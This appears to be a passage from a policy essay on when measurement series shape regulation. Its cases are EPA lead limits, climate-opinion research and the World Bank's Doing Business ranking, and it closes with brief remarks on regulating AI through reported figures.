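The most convincing test used timing. The amount of lead in a person's blood halves in about 30 days once exposure stops. If leaded petrol was the cause, the previous month's use of it should predict blood lead best, and use in the month before that should have about half the effect. Schwartz and colleagues found both patterns. Blood lead also rose every summer, when people drove more, and the same equation explained both the summer peaks and the long decline.

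In an experiment in Turin, researchers also changed the mix of lead isotopes in petrol and tracked the mix in residents' blood. They estimated that at least 25 percent of the lead in the blood came from petrol. The true share could be higher because the isotope mix in blood was still changing when the trial ended. The result confirms that petrol was a cause, but it doesn't confirm the American figure of more than half.

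In March 1985 EPA cut the limit from 1.10 to 0.10 grams per gallon of leaded petrol, starting in January 1986. In its announcement, EPA (1985) expected almost a million fewer cases of children with blood lead above the CDC's new threshold by 1992. The data had come first, and the agency had based its health estimates on them. These are the costs and benefits for 1986 that Schwartz and colleagues calculated:

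| | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Cost to refiners | 608 |
| Children's health | 600 |
| Less of other pollutants | 222 |
| Lower vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |

Only the estimate for children's health depends on blood-lead data. Without that estimate, the benefits still come to $1,323 million, more than twice the cost. EPA had a second legal ground for the rule, because lead ruins the catalytic converters that clean car exhaust, and about 15 percent of the cars that needed unleaded petrol were running on leaded. So EPA could have justified a much lower limit without the survey. It might not have acted as fast, though, since its head, Lee Thomas, presented the rule mainly as a way to protect children.

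The survey probably made the most difference in 1982, when EPA had been leaning toward relaxing its limits on lead in petrol. New cars needed unleaded petrol, so leaded petrol would have declined without any health rule, but the health data made it decline sooner and further.

Two new studies of the survey data had linked lead to high blood pressure, and counting that link would have added $5.9 billion to the estimated benefits for 1986. EPA left the link out of its decision because other scientists had not yet had time to examine it.

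### Whether facts change opinions

A series could also influence policy through voters, who might demand action when they learn of a trend, but the evidence for this is weaker. According to Gallup figures cited by The Journalist's Resource, the share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 26 percent in 2004 to 41 percent in 2007, then fell to 28 percent in 2010, although carbon dioxide rose throughout that period.

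Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, combined 74 surveys into a quarterly measure of American concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010. They compared it with extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, politicians' statements and votes, campaigning, and the state of the economy. Politicians' statements and votes had the largest effects, along with the economy. Scientific information had a minimal effect and extreme weather had none. From this they conclude that education alone is unlikely to raise concern.

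The study covers nine years, or only 36 quarters, which is too few to separate so many influences reliably. When the researchers added the previous quarter's concern to their model, none of the other factors remained statistically significant. They give reasons for leaving it out, but the result depends on that choice. The design also can't detect a slow effect. A curve that rises steadily for 50 years might permanently raise concern without explaining why concern rose in 2007 and fell in 2010.

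Also in 2012, Dan Kahan and colleagues published a survey of 1,540 American adults that tested their knowledge of science and skill with numbers. Overall, people with higher scores were very slightly less worried about climate change, with correlations of −0.05 for science knowledge and −0.09 for skill with numbers. They should have been more worried if ignorance were the main reason for indifference. Higher scores went with slightly more concern among people with egalitarian values, but with less concern among those who favoured hierarchy and individualism. The survey compared people who already differed in many ways, so it can't show what happens when someone learns a new fact.

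Experiments can test whether information changes people's beliefs and their support for policy. In 2024, Bojana Većkalov and colleagues reported an experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries, some of whom read that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Reading this raised people's estimates of the agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, but it moved their beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 and had no direct effect on their support for public action. If answers follow a bell curve, a random reader of the message would give a higher estimate of the agreement than a random non-reader about 63 percent of the time. For beliefs about climate change, the figure is at most 53 percent, where 50 percent would mean no effect. In a 2022 experiment, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found that accurate science reporting improved people's factual beliefs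 about climate change, but the improvement soon faded.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because a new fact usually changes the belief it is directly about and has much less effect on which policies people support. Experiments with graphs found much the same. None of these studies tested decades of exposure to a series, but they give little reason to expect that publishing one will create public pressure. In the case of lead, the survey's most important readers were a few officials, judges and doctors.

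### When the indicator becomes a target

Some indicators do influence governments. From 2005 the World Bank's *Doing Business* reports ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found in 2019 that governments changed those rules faster once the Bank began to rank countries. The Bank had already published much of the underlying data, which suggests that the ranking itself had an effect. But the Bank was also encouraging reform in other ways, and other conditions changed in those years, so the ranking may explain only part of the increase.

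Kelley and Simmons found a similar effect in 2015 for human trafficking. The US government grades other countries on their efforts against it, and countries with poor grades were more likely to make trafficking a crime. But the United States can also withhold aid from the worst performers, and passing a law is easier than enforcing it.

*Doing Business* also shows how such influence can ruin a measurement. Its scores described the rules for an imaginary standard firm in a country's largest city, or in the two largest cities of very populous countries. A government could therefore improve its ranking by changing procedures in just one or two cities. India set out to improve its position and climbed from 142nd to 63rd in five years, with a score based only on Delhi and Mumbai. Some of the reforms were real and useful, but the ranking couldn't show whether firms elsewhere in India had noticed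 them.

The Bank also changed its method several times. Chile's ranking fell sharply under one president, but most of the fall disappeared when outside researchers recalculated the ranking with a constant method. In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale reported that Bank staff, under pressure from their superiors, had altered China's data for the 2018 edition, which kept China in 78th place instead of 85th. Kristalina Georgieva, one of the officials the firm named, denied wrongdoing. The Bank ended the series in September 2021.

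The manipulation is evidence that the ranking mattered, because people have little reason to falsify a number that has no influence. The governments with the most to gain from the ranking also supplied some of its information and helped to fund and govern the organisation that published it. Refiners had no comparable influence over the blood survey, because they couldn't change what was in the samples. Limits on AI based on pretraining loss would put companies closer to the position of the ranked governments, since the companies measure the loss themselves.

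### The conditions for influence

| Case | Decision close at hand | Remedy available | Body that had to respond | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide, 1965 | None | Only reflective particles | None | More research |
| Carbon dioxide, 2007–2009 | Vehicle standards | Cars that burn less fuel | EPA, after the Supreme Court's ruling | Limits, until the 2026 repeal |
| Blood lead, 1982 and 1985 | Limit under review | Other ways to raise octane, with existing equipment | EPA, under the Clean Air Act | Much stricter limits |

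When the series changed a rule, officials already had a decision to make, knew of a remedy they could afford, and had a legal duty to respond. Of these, the affordable remedy may matter most. EPA estimated that nearly eliminating lead from petrol would cost about $600 million a year, while replacing fossil fuels means rebuilding much of the economy. Precision doesn't explain the difference in the two series' effect on policy, because the carbon dioxide record was more precise than the lead series.

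Three rows can't prove a general rule, especially since all three series are famous. Other good records probably met all three conditions and changed nothing. The lead rule of 1973 also shows that a legal duty and a lawsuit can produce action before good data exist. The conditions are most useful as questions to ask before starting a series: which decision it should inform, what anyone could do about a bad result, and who would have to answer for doing nothing.

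A law can supply the third condition. Britain's Climate Change Act requires the government to reply to the independent committee's yearly progress report by 15 October. The government doesn't have to follow the committee's advice, but it has to explain itself to Parliament. A law that requires regular figures on AI could also name the minister who has to respond to them.
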